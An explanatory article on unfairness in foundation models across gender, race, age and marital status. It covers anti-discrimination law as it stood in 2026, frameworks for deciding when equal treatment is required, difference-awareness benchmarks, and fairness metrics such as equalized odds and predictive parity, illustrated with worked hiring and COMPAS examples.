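# Unfairness in foundation models across gender, race, age and marital status: definitions and how disparities appear

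## Protected attributes, discrimination and foundation models

A foundation model is a computer model that developers train on broad data, such as a large share of the public web, and that they or others then use for many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Other foundation models handle images as well as text. Companies and individuals use these models, or are trying them out, to rank job applications, assess borrowers, summarise medical notes and give advice. A foundation model is unfair when a person's gender, race, age or marital status changes how it evaluates or serves that person in a task where the attribute should not matter.

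People worried about automated decisions before foundation models existed. Lenders have used statistical credit scores for decades, and a conventional score has one purpose. Its designers choose a limited set of inputs, such as income, debts and missed payments, leave out race and sex, and fit a formula to past loans with known outcomes. Leaving out race and sex never guaranteed fairness, since a postcode can stand in for race, but people could at least argue about a definite list of inputs.

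A foundation model has no fixed list of input variables, so a bank or employer that gives it a loan file or a CV as ordinary text gives it everything in the document, including the applicant's name, college, a six-year gap in employment and the style of the writing. The developers also did not fit the model to that bank's repayments, so there may be no track record for this use. Many lenders and employers can use products built on the same model, in which case a skew from its training may affect the same applicant at the bank, in a job application and at the doctor's surgery. Responsibility is split between the developer, which does not know every use of the model, and the bank, which did not train it.

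Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh (2024), in *Position*, contrast foundation models with conventional models, which learn from smaller datasets made for one task and whose disparities usually come from that dataset. A foundation model uses a single internal representation of language and people for every later task. If a group is scarce in the training data, or varied in ways that training captures badly, the model represents that group crudely. *Position* argues that this leads to several problems together: lower accuracy, more invented facts, more memorised personal details, and answers that change with small changes of wording. It is a position paper that reasons from other people's experiments and does not measure the whole chain from training data to these problems. The argument is also more plausible for speakers of a thinly documented dialect than for women or married people, about whom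 the web holds plenty of text. For women and married people, the content of that text probably matters more than the amount.

### Attribute, disparity, unfairness

Protected attributes are personal characteristics, such as gender, race, age and marital status, that by law or on ethical grounds should not affect certain decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. A disparity is a measured difference between groups. If a bank's model recommends approval for 62% of married applicants and 50% of divorced ones, the disparity is 12 percentage points. This difference alone does not show whether the model is unfair, because married applicants more often have a second income to help with repayments, and a lender may reasonably consider income.

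Now suppose a clerk resubmits the woman's file, changing only "divorced" to "married", and the recommendation switches from refusal to approval. Her marital status has altered a result that should have depended on her ability to repay. This is unfair, a judgement that rests on the view that marital status should not count in lending. Congress took that view in 1974, when it first barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Even if the bank approved married and divorced applicants at the same rate, it could still refuse this woman because she is divorced.

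Foundation models can harm people in three ways, which researchers often call allocative, quality-of-service and representational harms. An allocative harm is the refusal of something, such as a loan, a job or a flat. A quality-of-service harm is poorer service, as when a chatbot explains mortgage options less accurately to some people than to others. A representational harm is a demeaning or stereotyped portrayal, which may occur without any decision about a particular person. Examples collected by Farnadi and colleagues include voice assistants that misinterpret commands in a regional accent (poorer service) and image generators that show certain professions mainly as one gender or ethnicity (portrayal). Refusals and poorer service are the main subject here, but portrayal is relevant when a stereotype influences a decision, for instance when an association between nursing and women keeps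 a man from getting an interview.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, such as rejecting a job applicant for being Black. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying the same rule to everyone when it disadvantages one group without adequate justification.

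The founding American case on disparate impact is Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbade the requirements even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. A trial now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The complainant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer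 does, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Under British and EU law, the employer's rule is justified if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Bias in a foundation model can be hard to classify as direct or indirect discrimination. If a CV screener gives a lower score when only the name changes, from one common among white Americans to one common among Black Americans, the result looks like direct discrimination. But the employer may not know about it, and disparate-treatment claims in the United States generally depend on the decision-maker's motive. An American applicant rejected by software will therefore often find disparate impact the easier claim, since it requires no proof of intent. Motive matters less in Britain. In 1990 the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination where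 a council gave free swimming to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, although the council only meant to help pensioners.

### The four-fifths rule

Since 1978 US agencies have had a rule of thumb for how large a gap in hiring deserves attention. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted jointly that year, and it works on selection rates. A selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. If one group's rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally take that as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an AI screener passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. Then

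42% ÷ 60% = 0.70,

which is below 0.80, and the employer would have to justify the screener. Had 50 women passed, the ratio would have been 0.83.

The four-fifths rule is crude. If five of ten men and three of ten women are successful, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily explain the difference. With large numbers, the rule can miss a real disparity. A screener that passes 50% of 50,000 men and 45% of 50,000 women has a ratio of 0.9, which satisfies the rule, yet it passes 2,500 fewer women, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. The guidelines therefore allow smaller differences to count as adverse impact if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms, and American courts have questioned the 80% threshold since the 1980s. The ratio also does not account for whether the rejected applicants were qualified, as other fairness measures do. The guidelines cover only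 race, sex and ethnic group, so a screener that rejected nearly everyone over 50 could still satisfy the rule.

An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact is supposed to validate it, for example with a study showing that scores predict job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for that type of study alone. When a general language model ranks CVs from a typed instruction, such evidence is unlikely to exist unless the employer collects it.

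### Which laws protect which attributes

The protection a person can rely on depends on the country and on the kind of decision.

| Law | Gender | Race | Age | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal employment law (Title VII; Age Discrimination in Employment Act) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from age 40 | No, though some states add it |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some permitted uses | Yes |
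| UK Equality Act 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Only marriage and civil partnership, and only at work |
| EU equality directives | Yes, at work and in goods and services | Yes, at work and in goods and services | At work only | Not as a ground of its own |

Legal protection is least consistent for marital status. A divorced woman could bring a marital-status claim against a bank under US credit law. In Britain she would have to argue that the bank had discriminated by sex, because the Equality Act does not protect people for being divorced or single, and in lending it does not protect married people either.

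### The law in late 2026

The table shows which attributes the laws cover, but what counts as discrimination under the American laws is now in dispute. On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority and to review pending cases and existing court settlements that depended on it. He also directed the Attorney General to begin repealing the regulations that provide for it under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and to look for grounds on which federal law might override similar state rules. An executive order cannot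 amend a statute, so this one did not change Title VII.

The agencies have largely done as Trump asked. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations effective December 10, 2025, without inviting public comment (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program). The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same effective June 11, 2026. The education and health departments followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026; LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*). By August, the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

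In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, deleted the "effects test" from those rules and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Treating an applicant worse because of race or marital status remains unlawful. The bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to focus on statements of intent to discriminate, and no longer on statements that merely leave a negative impression. This could matter for lenders that let a chatbot talk to customers. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports roughly 64,500 public comments, most of them opposed, and an effective date of July 21, 2026.

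In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, on June 9, 2026, that the agency's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues mainly that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it, and adds that almost any job requirement is likely to have a disparate impact on some group. The office treats disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. In its view, aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The office expressly did not address the age discrimination statute.

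Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, takes nearly the opposite view. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain, and that the useful question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. That argument has some force for software, because a foundation model can mark down a group without anyone intending it, and a test for probable intent will tend to miss such a case. The Office of Legal Counsel's worry also applies to software. An employer who picks one model over another to shrink a racial gap is making a choice with race in mind, and the office treats even neutral-looking steps as intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance.

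The DOJ opinion does not change Title VII, and private plaintiffs can still sue for disparate impact (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). However, the four-fifths rule is losing its official standing. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has dropped the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations, and the EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of them. According to an article in the National Law Review, the EEOC's final rule was projected for November 2026, taking effect from January 2027, but had not been issued when the article appeared.

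Courts will now have to decide much of this. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over its credit rule, according to an announcement for one of the groups representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). States have set their own rules and been sued by those who think the rules go too far. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, and mortgage lenders asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it forces them toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

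In the European Union, the dispute has been about when the AI Act's duties should start. The Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes systems used in employment and credit assessment as high-risk and places special duties on those who supply and use them. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation has been in force since July 27. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to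 detect bias. This is useful because a company that holds no data on race cannot easily measure racial disparities.

The EU's equality directives already allow a Black applicant to bring a race discrimination claim if a bank's model rejects their application. However, the AI Act's requirements that the system's supplier examine its data for bias and document how the system works will not apply until December 2027.

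## Which tasks call for equal treatment

In an equal-treatment task, two people who differ only in a protected attribute should get the same result. Assessing a loan application is such a task for marital status in the United States, because federal law prohibits lenders from discriminating on that basis. But people also use foundation models for many tasks that no discrimination statute mentions, such as choosing photographs for a brochure, and for some where ignoring gender or age would be a mistake, such as recommending a cancer screening test. Anyone who tests a model for unfairness has to decide whether a task calls for equal treatment before measuring anything, since the same gap between men and women can be unfair in one task and correct in another.

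### Agreement and purpose

*Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) studies CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. A user can give CLIP photographs and two labels, such as "doctor" and "nurse", and it assigns each photograph to the label that fits better, without any training on that task. Ali and colleagues sort computer vision tasks by whether the labels concern people, whether people from many backgrounds would agree on the right label, and whether the user wants a judgement about each person or a varied sample.

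If the labels do not concern people, as in telling cats from dogs, Ali and colleagues look only at accuracy. They leave aside harder cases, such as a search for "beautiful building" that returns mostly churches. If the labels concern people and nearly everyone would agree on them, as with whether someone is wearing glasses, the model should detect glasses equally often on the women and the men who wear them. If people would not agree, as with "criminal" and "innocent person", there is no correct label against which to count errors, so they ask for demographic parity, meaning that the model applies the label to the same share of each group. They also ask for parity with "doctor" and "nurse" when nobody has recorded the real jobs of the people in the photographs.

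When a task calls for a varied sample, Ali and colleagues want equal numbers from each group, even if the collection has far more pictures of one group. Suppose a university is choosing pictures of scientists for a recruitment campaign. No scientist loses a job or a loan if their picture is left out, but students who never see a scientist like themselves may decide that the career is not for them.

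| | Judgement about each person | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|
| People would agree on the label | Equal true positive rates | Equal numbers of correct results from each group |
| People would disagree | Equal selection rates | Equal numbers of results from each group |

Agreement among labellers is an unreliable guide, though. Ali and colleagues accept that one group of labellers can agree and still be wrong in other people's eyes. They mention that Microsoft withdrew a service that inferred emotions, citing a lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are. Demographic parity is also a weak safeguard for a label like "criminal", because a model that applied the label at random to 5% of men and 5% of women would satisfy it. The sensible course is not to judge criminality from a photograph at all.

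Lending and hiring raise a more basic question about which personal characteristics a decision-maker may consider. Even when everyone agrees on whether a borrower repaid, the bank still needs to know whether it may use the borrower's age to predict repayment.

### Fair Equality of Chances

The principle of Fair Equality of Chances addresses which tasks call for equal treatment. It grew out of equality of opportunity, an ideal that philosophers have debated for half a century and economists have modeled formally. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) connects those economic models to machine learning. In these models, a person's outcome depends on circumstances and on "effort", a label for everything that can morally justify inequality. A fair policy makes outcomes depend only on effort, as far as possible.

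Effort is a better basis for choosing among job applicants than among hospital patients, whose claim to treatment rests on need. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2024) therefore refers more broadly to features that justify unequal outcomes. Under its principle, a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in those features have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm. *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) adapts the principle to models that produce text and images. A tester has to name the benefit or harm at stake, the morally arbitrary factors, which should not affect it, and the morally decisive factors, which may. Decisive factors can be based on need, rights or merit.

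Write *s* for a person's arbitrary factors, *d* for the decisive ones, and *F* for the distribution of benefit or harm that the model produces. The model is fair if, for every value of *d* and any two values *s* and *s′*,

F(· | s, d) = F(· | s′, d).

The bar means "among people with", and the dot stands for every possible amount of benefit. In words, people with the same decisive factors have the same prospects, whatever their arbitrary factors. A task is an equal-treatment task for a protected attribute if that attribute is one of the arbitrary factors.

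In a loan decision, the benefit is getting the money on affordable terms. A US lender might sort the facts in the file like this:

| Fact in the file | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, missed payments | Decisive | They bear on ability to repay |
| Gender, race, marital status | Arbitrary | Credit law bars lenders from holding them against an applicant |
| Name, style of writing | Arbitrary | They say little about repayment and can reveal gender or race |
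| Age | Disputed | Credit law permits some uses |
| Six-year career gap | Disputed | It may affect future income, but mothers are more likely to have one |
| Postcode | Disputed | It affects the value of a house offered as security, but can stand in for race |

Now return to the bank whose model recommended approval for 62% of married applicants and 50% of divorced ones. Suppose it approves 80% of applicants with strong finances and 30% of those with weak finances, whether they are married or divorced. If 64% of the married applicants have strong finances, and 40% of the divorced ones, then

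married: 0.64 × 80% + 0.36 × 30% = 62%

divorced: 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 30% = 50%.

The gap comes entirely from finances, so the model satisfies the principle. It would violate the principle if it approved 80% of married applicants with strong finances but only 65% of divorced applicants with equally strong finances.

Because the condition covers the whole distribution, equal averages are not enough. If every woman with certain finances pays 6% interest, while half the men with the same finances pay 5% and half pay 7%, both groups pay 6% on average but their rates are distributed differently.

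The disputed rows are harder because the same fact can be relevant to repayment and correlated with gender or race. Truong and colleagues suggest that developers either weaken the correlation or limit how much the factor counts and justify that limit. Their example is a paid subscription, which seems a fair reason for better service but excludes poorer users. For career gaps, a lender could weaken the correlation by ignoring any gap once the applicant has been back at work for a year.

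The choice of decisive factor also determines which statistical test applies. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari's poster *Fair equality of chances* shows that, under certain conditions, the principle becomes equalized odds when actual repayment is the decisive factor and the loan is the benefit. When the decision is the decisive factor and the true outcome is the benefit, the principle becomes predictive parity, meaning that favourable decisions are correct equally often in each group.

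Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this does not settle which factors are arbitrary, but it does expose tests designed without considering that question. They examined three widely used tests for stereotypes and found that all three assume every group warrants identical treatment. One compares how positive a model's text is after "My friend is a baker and we" and after the same words with "accountant". Another can compare a story about a janitor's day with one about an office worker's. A gloomier story about the janitor may reflect prejudice, but it may also reflect low pay and long hours.

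### When equal treatment is wrong

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) take this objection much further in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They argue that fairness research has come to treat any difference between groups as bias, although law and medicine often require people to recognise differences.

Most of Wang and colleagues' examples of treating groups differently come from law. US conscription covers only men. A synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. A clothes shop that forbids headwear can refuse a baseball cap at an interview, but it generally has to accommodate a hijab. In asylum law, Protestants from Mexico could more reasonably argue religious persecution than Catholics could, based on 2014 data. In medicine, Wang and colleagues cite research in which clinical algorithms that ignored race did worse at correcting for racial disparities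 than algorithms that used it. This can happen when the quality of medical records differs by race. If clinics record family history less thoroughly for Black patients, a blank entry is weaker evidence of low risk for them, and an algorithm without race data cannot adjust for the difference.

They then reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models, published before August 2024. A model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. More than half only measured associations, such as by comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", without specifying whether the answer should reflect the job market as it is or as it ought to be.

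Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 questions. Four sets are factual and cover religion by country, the make-up of occupations, US discrimination law and asylum. The other four depend on value judgments about which assumptions about people and which phrases are more harmful, who should get extra help to enter an occupation, and who may use another culture's traditions. In each set, the model should distinguish between two groups in half the questions and treat them alike in the other half. It answers by choosing one of the groups or neither.

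DiffAware is the share of the difference questions that the model answers correctly. CtxtAware checks whether it also draws distinctions where it should not:

CtxtAware = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn on equal-treatment questions).

Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of the 1,000 difference questions and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of the 1,000 equal-treatment questions. Its DiffAware is 0.60 and its CtxtAware is 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75. Guessing scores one third on both measures.

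Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, two each from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o looked almost perfectly fair on two established benchmarks, with scores of 0.95 or more, but rarely reached 0.75 on the new measures. Across the ten models, those with more general knowledge had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

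When Wang and colleagues used four different prompts to tell three of the larger models to avoid bias, DiffAware fell in nearly every case, with the asylum questions the main exception. When told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would switch to answering that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences raised DiffAware on the value-based questions but generally lowered CtxtAware.

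The factual questions are easier to defend, because a model that gets the law wrong is no use to a lawyer or job applicant. The value-based questions are more debatable. For example, to score well, a model has to answer that Black Americans, not white Americans, should benefit from a greater effort to increase their numbers among management analysts. The Office of Legal Counsel might call such an effort discrimination. A low score on these questions may mean that a model misses a relevant difference, or only that its answers follow a different view of affirmative action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the value-based questions embed values, and advise against averaging scores across the eight sets.

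### A missing ability or a shortcut

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that models may score low on DiffAware even when they can recognise relevant differences. A model that has to work out both whether a difference matters and what follows from it in a single answer may fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues split the task in two. The model first reads two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal liberties and one about arranging inequalities to benefit the least advantaged. It then labels the question "liberty" (treat the groups alike) or "difference" before answering it. They ran ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on the four value-based question sets. They compared the two-step method with a direct question, a request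 to remove bias, the principles without the labelling step, and a prompt with two solved examples from the same set. The two-step method gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 model and question-set pairings.

Averages over the ten models show what it cost. Overall accuracy counts the difference questions and the equal-treatment questions together.

| Question set | DiffAware, direct | DiffAware, two-step | Overall accuracy, direct | Overall accuracy, two-step |
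|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Harmful phrases | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Help entering an occupation | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural traditions | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

The models improved overall on the first two sets. On the occupation questions, DiffAware rose by 28 points but overall accuracy did not change, because the models now also singled out a group when they should have treated both groups alike. Eight of the ten models labelled more than 96% of those questions "difference", although that label was correct for only half.

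Zhang and colleagues also replaced the models' labels with correct or deliberately wrong ones. Correct labels raised average accuracy on the occupation questions to 77%, so the labelling step had been limiting accuracy there. On the harmful-assumption questions, accuracy was 41% with correct labels and 39% with wrong ones, which suggests that the gain on those questions had little to do with telling the two kinds of question apart.

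They also looked inside seven of the models and found units that responded more strongly to one label than to the other. Switching off 100 of these units in each layer lowered scores by 14 points on difference questions and 20 points on equal-treatment questions, while switching off random units lowered them by 1.4 points at most. When the models answered directly, the units tied to equal treatment were more active in over 70% of cases in six of the seven models. This is consistent with equal treatment being the default, but because the researchers found the units by swapping the label, some may respond to the word "liberty" or "difference" more than to any principle of fairness.

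The shortcut explanation fits some of the scores better than others. On harmful phrases, Qwen2.5-7B answered 8% of the difference questions correctly and nearly all of the equal-treatment ones, as expected of a model that favors equal treatment by habit. But on harmful assumptions, five of the ten models almost always singled someone out when asked directly, and answered about 1% or fewer of the equal-treatment questions correctly.

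Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, found a similar excess when they asked Llama-3-8B only whether a correct answer depended on group differences. In their examples, religion is relevant when a Catholic diocese wants a Catholic to direct religious education, but ethnicity is irrelevant when a manager hires a software engineer. The model answered yes to 88.6% of the questions, although yes was correct for 50.2%. It was right on only 11.3% of the questions that called for equal treatment. Further training raised that to 72.6%, but the first round of training also made some explanations worse. In the diocese example, the model answered correctly but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding.

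Together, these results suggest that models can recognise at least some group differences, since changing the prompt produces many more correct answers. However, these models are bad at telling when a difference matters. A model that treats everyone alike can therefore pass a test of equal treatment but give wrong answers to questions where group differences matter, such as those about the draft or a hijab.

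### Hard cases

Anthropic's discrimination test covers 70 kinds of decision, including whether to go on a date with someone, and counts it as discrimination if the answer changes with the person's age, gender or race. Wang and colleagues object that nobody has to be equally willing to date people of every age and gender. They are right about the person choosing, whose own attraction is a decisive factor. But a dating app that shows Black users to fewer people, including people who have expressed no preference about race, is distributing a benefit on arbitrary grounds. The app should therefore treat users equally when it ranks profiles, but a chatbot doesn't have to when a user asks for help choosing between two people.

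Within a single task, such as life insurance underwriting, whether equal treatment is appropriate can depend on the attribute. A 60-year-old is much more likely than a 30-year-old to die during a ten-year policy, so a model that quoted both the same price would price the risk poorly. A test that changed only the age and required the same price would mark the better model as biased.

But prediction alone cannot justify this. Women live longer than men on average, yet the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer use sex to set premiums. American insurers once charged Black customers more based on mortality tables, and few people would defend that now. A better argument for pricing by age is that nearly everyone who pays the higher price at 60 could have had the lower one at 30, whereas a man cannot get women's rates at any age.

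With medical advice, much depends on how the tester defines the benefit. A chatbot that recommends cervical screening to women but not to men fails if the benefit is receiving the same words, but passes if it is advice that suits the patient's body. The need for screening depends on anatomy, for which gender is a good but imperfect proxy. A transgender man who has a cervix needs the screening, and a woman who has had hers removed usually does not. The chatbot should still treat men and women equally in other respects. If a man and a woman of the same age describe the same crushing chest pain, their sex does not justify telling only the man to call an ambulance.

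The right mix of men and women in an image search for doctors depends on what the user wants the pictures for. Suppose a collection has 80 pictures of male doctors and 20 of female doctors, and a search returns ten. An impartial search returns about eight men and two women, giving every picture a 10% chance of appearing. A varied search returns five of each, giving each picture of a woman a 25% chance and each picture of a man about 6%. Ali and colleagues searched separately for female and male doctors and took half the results from each. This did well on both impartiality and variety, but mainly because most of their collections had similar numbers of men and women.

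The impartial search is fairer for a directory that patients use to find a doctor, because each doctor has a claim to the same visibility. The varied sample is better for illustrating a careers leaflet. Neither rule suits a picture meant to show a particular time and place. In 2024, for example, Google apologised after Gemini produced a racially diverse group when asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era.

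## Comparing groups: selection rates, errors and their conflicts

When a task calls for equal treatment, testers often begin by comparing how a model treats whole groups. Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen 100 job applicants from group A, of whom 60 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 are qualified. In each group, the model accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

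| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 48 | 32 |
| Qualified, rejected | 12 | 8 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 4 | 6 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 36 | 54 |
| All accepted | 52 | 38 |

Whether this model counts as fair depends on which of these numbers the tester compares.

### Four measures

In the formulas below, P(accepted | A) is the share of group A that the model accepts, and P(accepted | qualified, A) is the share of A's qualified applicants that it accepts.

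Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(accepted | A) = P(accepted | B).

Applicants from each group should have the same chance of acceptance. The model fails this test because it accepts 52% of applicants from group A and 38% from group B. The ratio of the two rates is 0.73, so the model also fails the four-fifths rule.

Equal opportunity applies only to the qualified:

P(accepted | qualified, A) = P(accepted | qualified, B).

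This share is the true positive rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the measure, using the example that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The model meets this standard because its true positive rate is 80% in both groups.

Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds a second condition for the unqualified:

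P(accepted | unqualified, A) = P(accepted | unqualified, B).

This share is the false positive rate. It is 10% in both groups, so the model satisfies equalized odds.

Predictive parity compares how often an acceptance is correct:

P(qualified | accepted, A) = P(qualified | accepted, B).

Of the 52 people the model accepts from group A, 48 (92%) are qualified, compared with 32 of the 38 (84%) it accepts from group B. The model therefore fails predictive parity, which requires these percentages to be equal.

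A qualified applicant from B is as likely to be accepted as one from A, so has no obvious complaint. But a manager who hires everyone the model accepts will find that about one in six recruits from B cannot do the job, compared with one in thirteen from A, and may start to doubt all the recruits from B.

Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on two grounds. It can hold even if the employer selects carelessly from one group. If the employer drew 52 people from B by lot, the selection rates would match, but only about 21 of the 52 would be qualified. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect model, which would accept 60 people from A and 40 from B. The resulting ratio of 0.67 is lower than the flawed model's.

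A perfectly accurate model always satisfies equalized odds. The criterion also shifts the burden of poor information to the employer. If the employer knows little about applicants from B and the model makes more mistakes with them, the employer has to find better information or accept equally poor decisions about A. The weakness of equalized odds is that it does not correct existing differences in qualifications. If fewer people in B are qualified because employers have long refused to train them, a model can satisfy equalized odds perfectly and leave that gap unchanged.

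### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported a gap in false positive rates, with COMPAS rating Black defendants who did not reoffend high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool had predictive parity, meaning that its high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups.

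Both were right about the data, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed. The argument rests on an equation that ties the measures together. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that is qualified (or, for COMPAS, that reoffends). Let PPV be the share of positive decisions that are correct, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates. Then

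FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

This is only counting. In the hiring example, the three factors are

group A: 60/40 × 4/48 × 0.8 = 0.10

group B: 40/60 × 6/32 × 0.8 = 0.10.

The first factor depends only on the applicants, and is 1.5 for A and 0.67 for B. If the employer requires the same PPV and TPR in both groups, A's false positive rate has to be 2.25 times B's.

So when base rates differ, a yes-or-no rule that accepts some qualified and some unqualified people cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds. A model that accepted 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and none of the unqualified ones would satisfy both, because its PPV would be 100% and its FPR zero in each group, whatever the base rates.

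Chouldechova used records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, equal PPV and equal TPR would give Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, charge and criminal record.

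Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores between 0 and 1, such as an estimated probability that a borrower will repay. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.7, 70% turn out to be positive cases.
- Balance for the positive class: positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
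- Balance for the negative class: negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if the two groups have the same base rate or the available information predicts every person's outcome with certainty.

The hiring example shows why. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of qualified applicants, which is 60 in A and 40 in B. If qualified applicants average 0.8 in both groups, their scores in A add up to 48, leaving 12 points for the 40 unqualified applicants, an average of 0.30. In B they add up to 32, leaving 8 points for 60 unqualified applicants, an average of 0.13. The averages can match across groups for both qualified and unqualified applicants only if prediction is perfect, with every qualified applicant scoring 1 and every unqualified applicant scoring 0.

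Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The results hold no matter what produces the scores, so they apply to a loan officer as much as to a language model.

Their conditions are stricter than predictive parity, which concerns only the people a model accepts. The earlier model, which accepts 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, rejects 52 people from A, of whom 12 are qualified (23%), and 68 from B, of whom 8 are qualified (12%). Calibration fails because a rejected person from A is about twice as likely to be qualified as one from B.

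An employer or court has to give up at least one fairness criterion. The employer could keep equal opportunity and gain predictive parity by accepting five more unqualified applicants from A. About 84% of the people accepted from each group would then be qualified, but unqualified applicants would have a 22.5% chance of acceptance in A and only 10% in B. The selection ratio would also fall to 0.67.

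With COMPAS, equalising the false positive rates while keeping predictive parity would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity and equalise the error rates.

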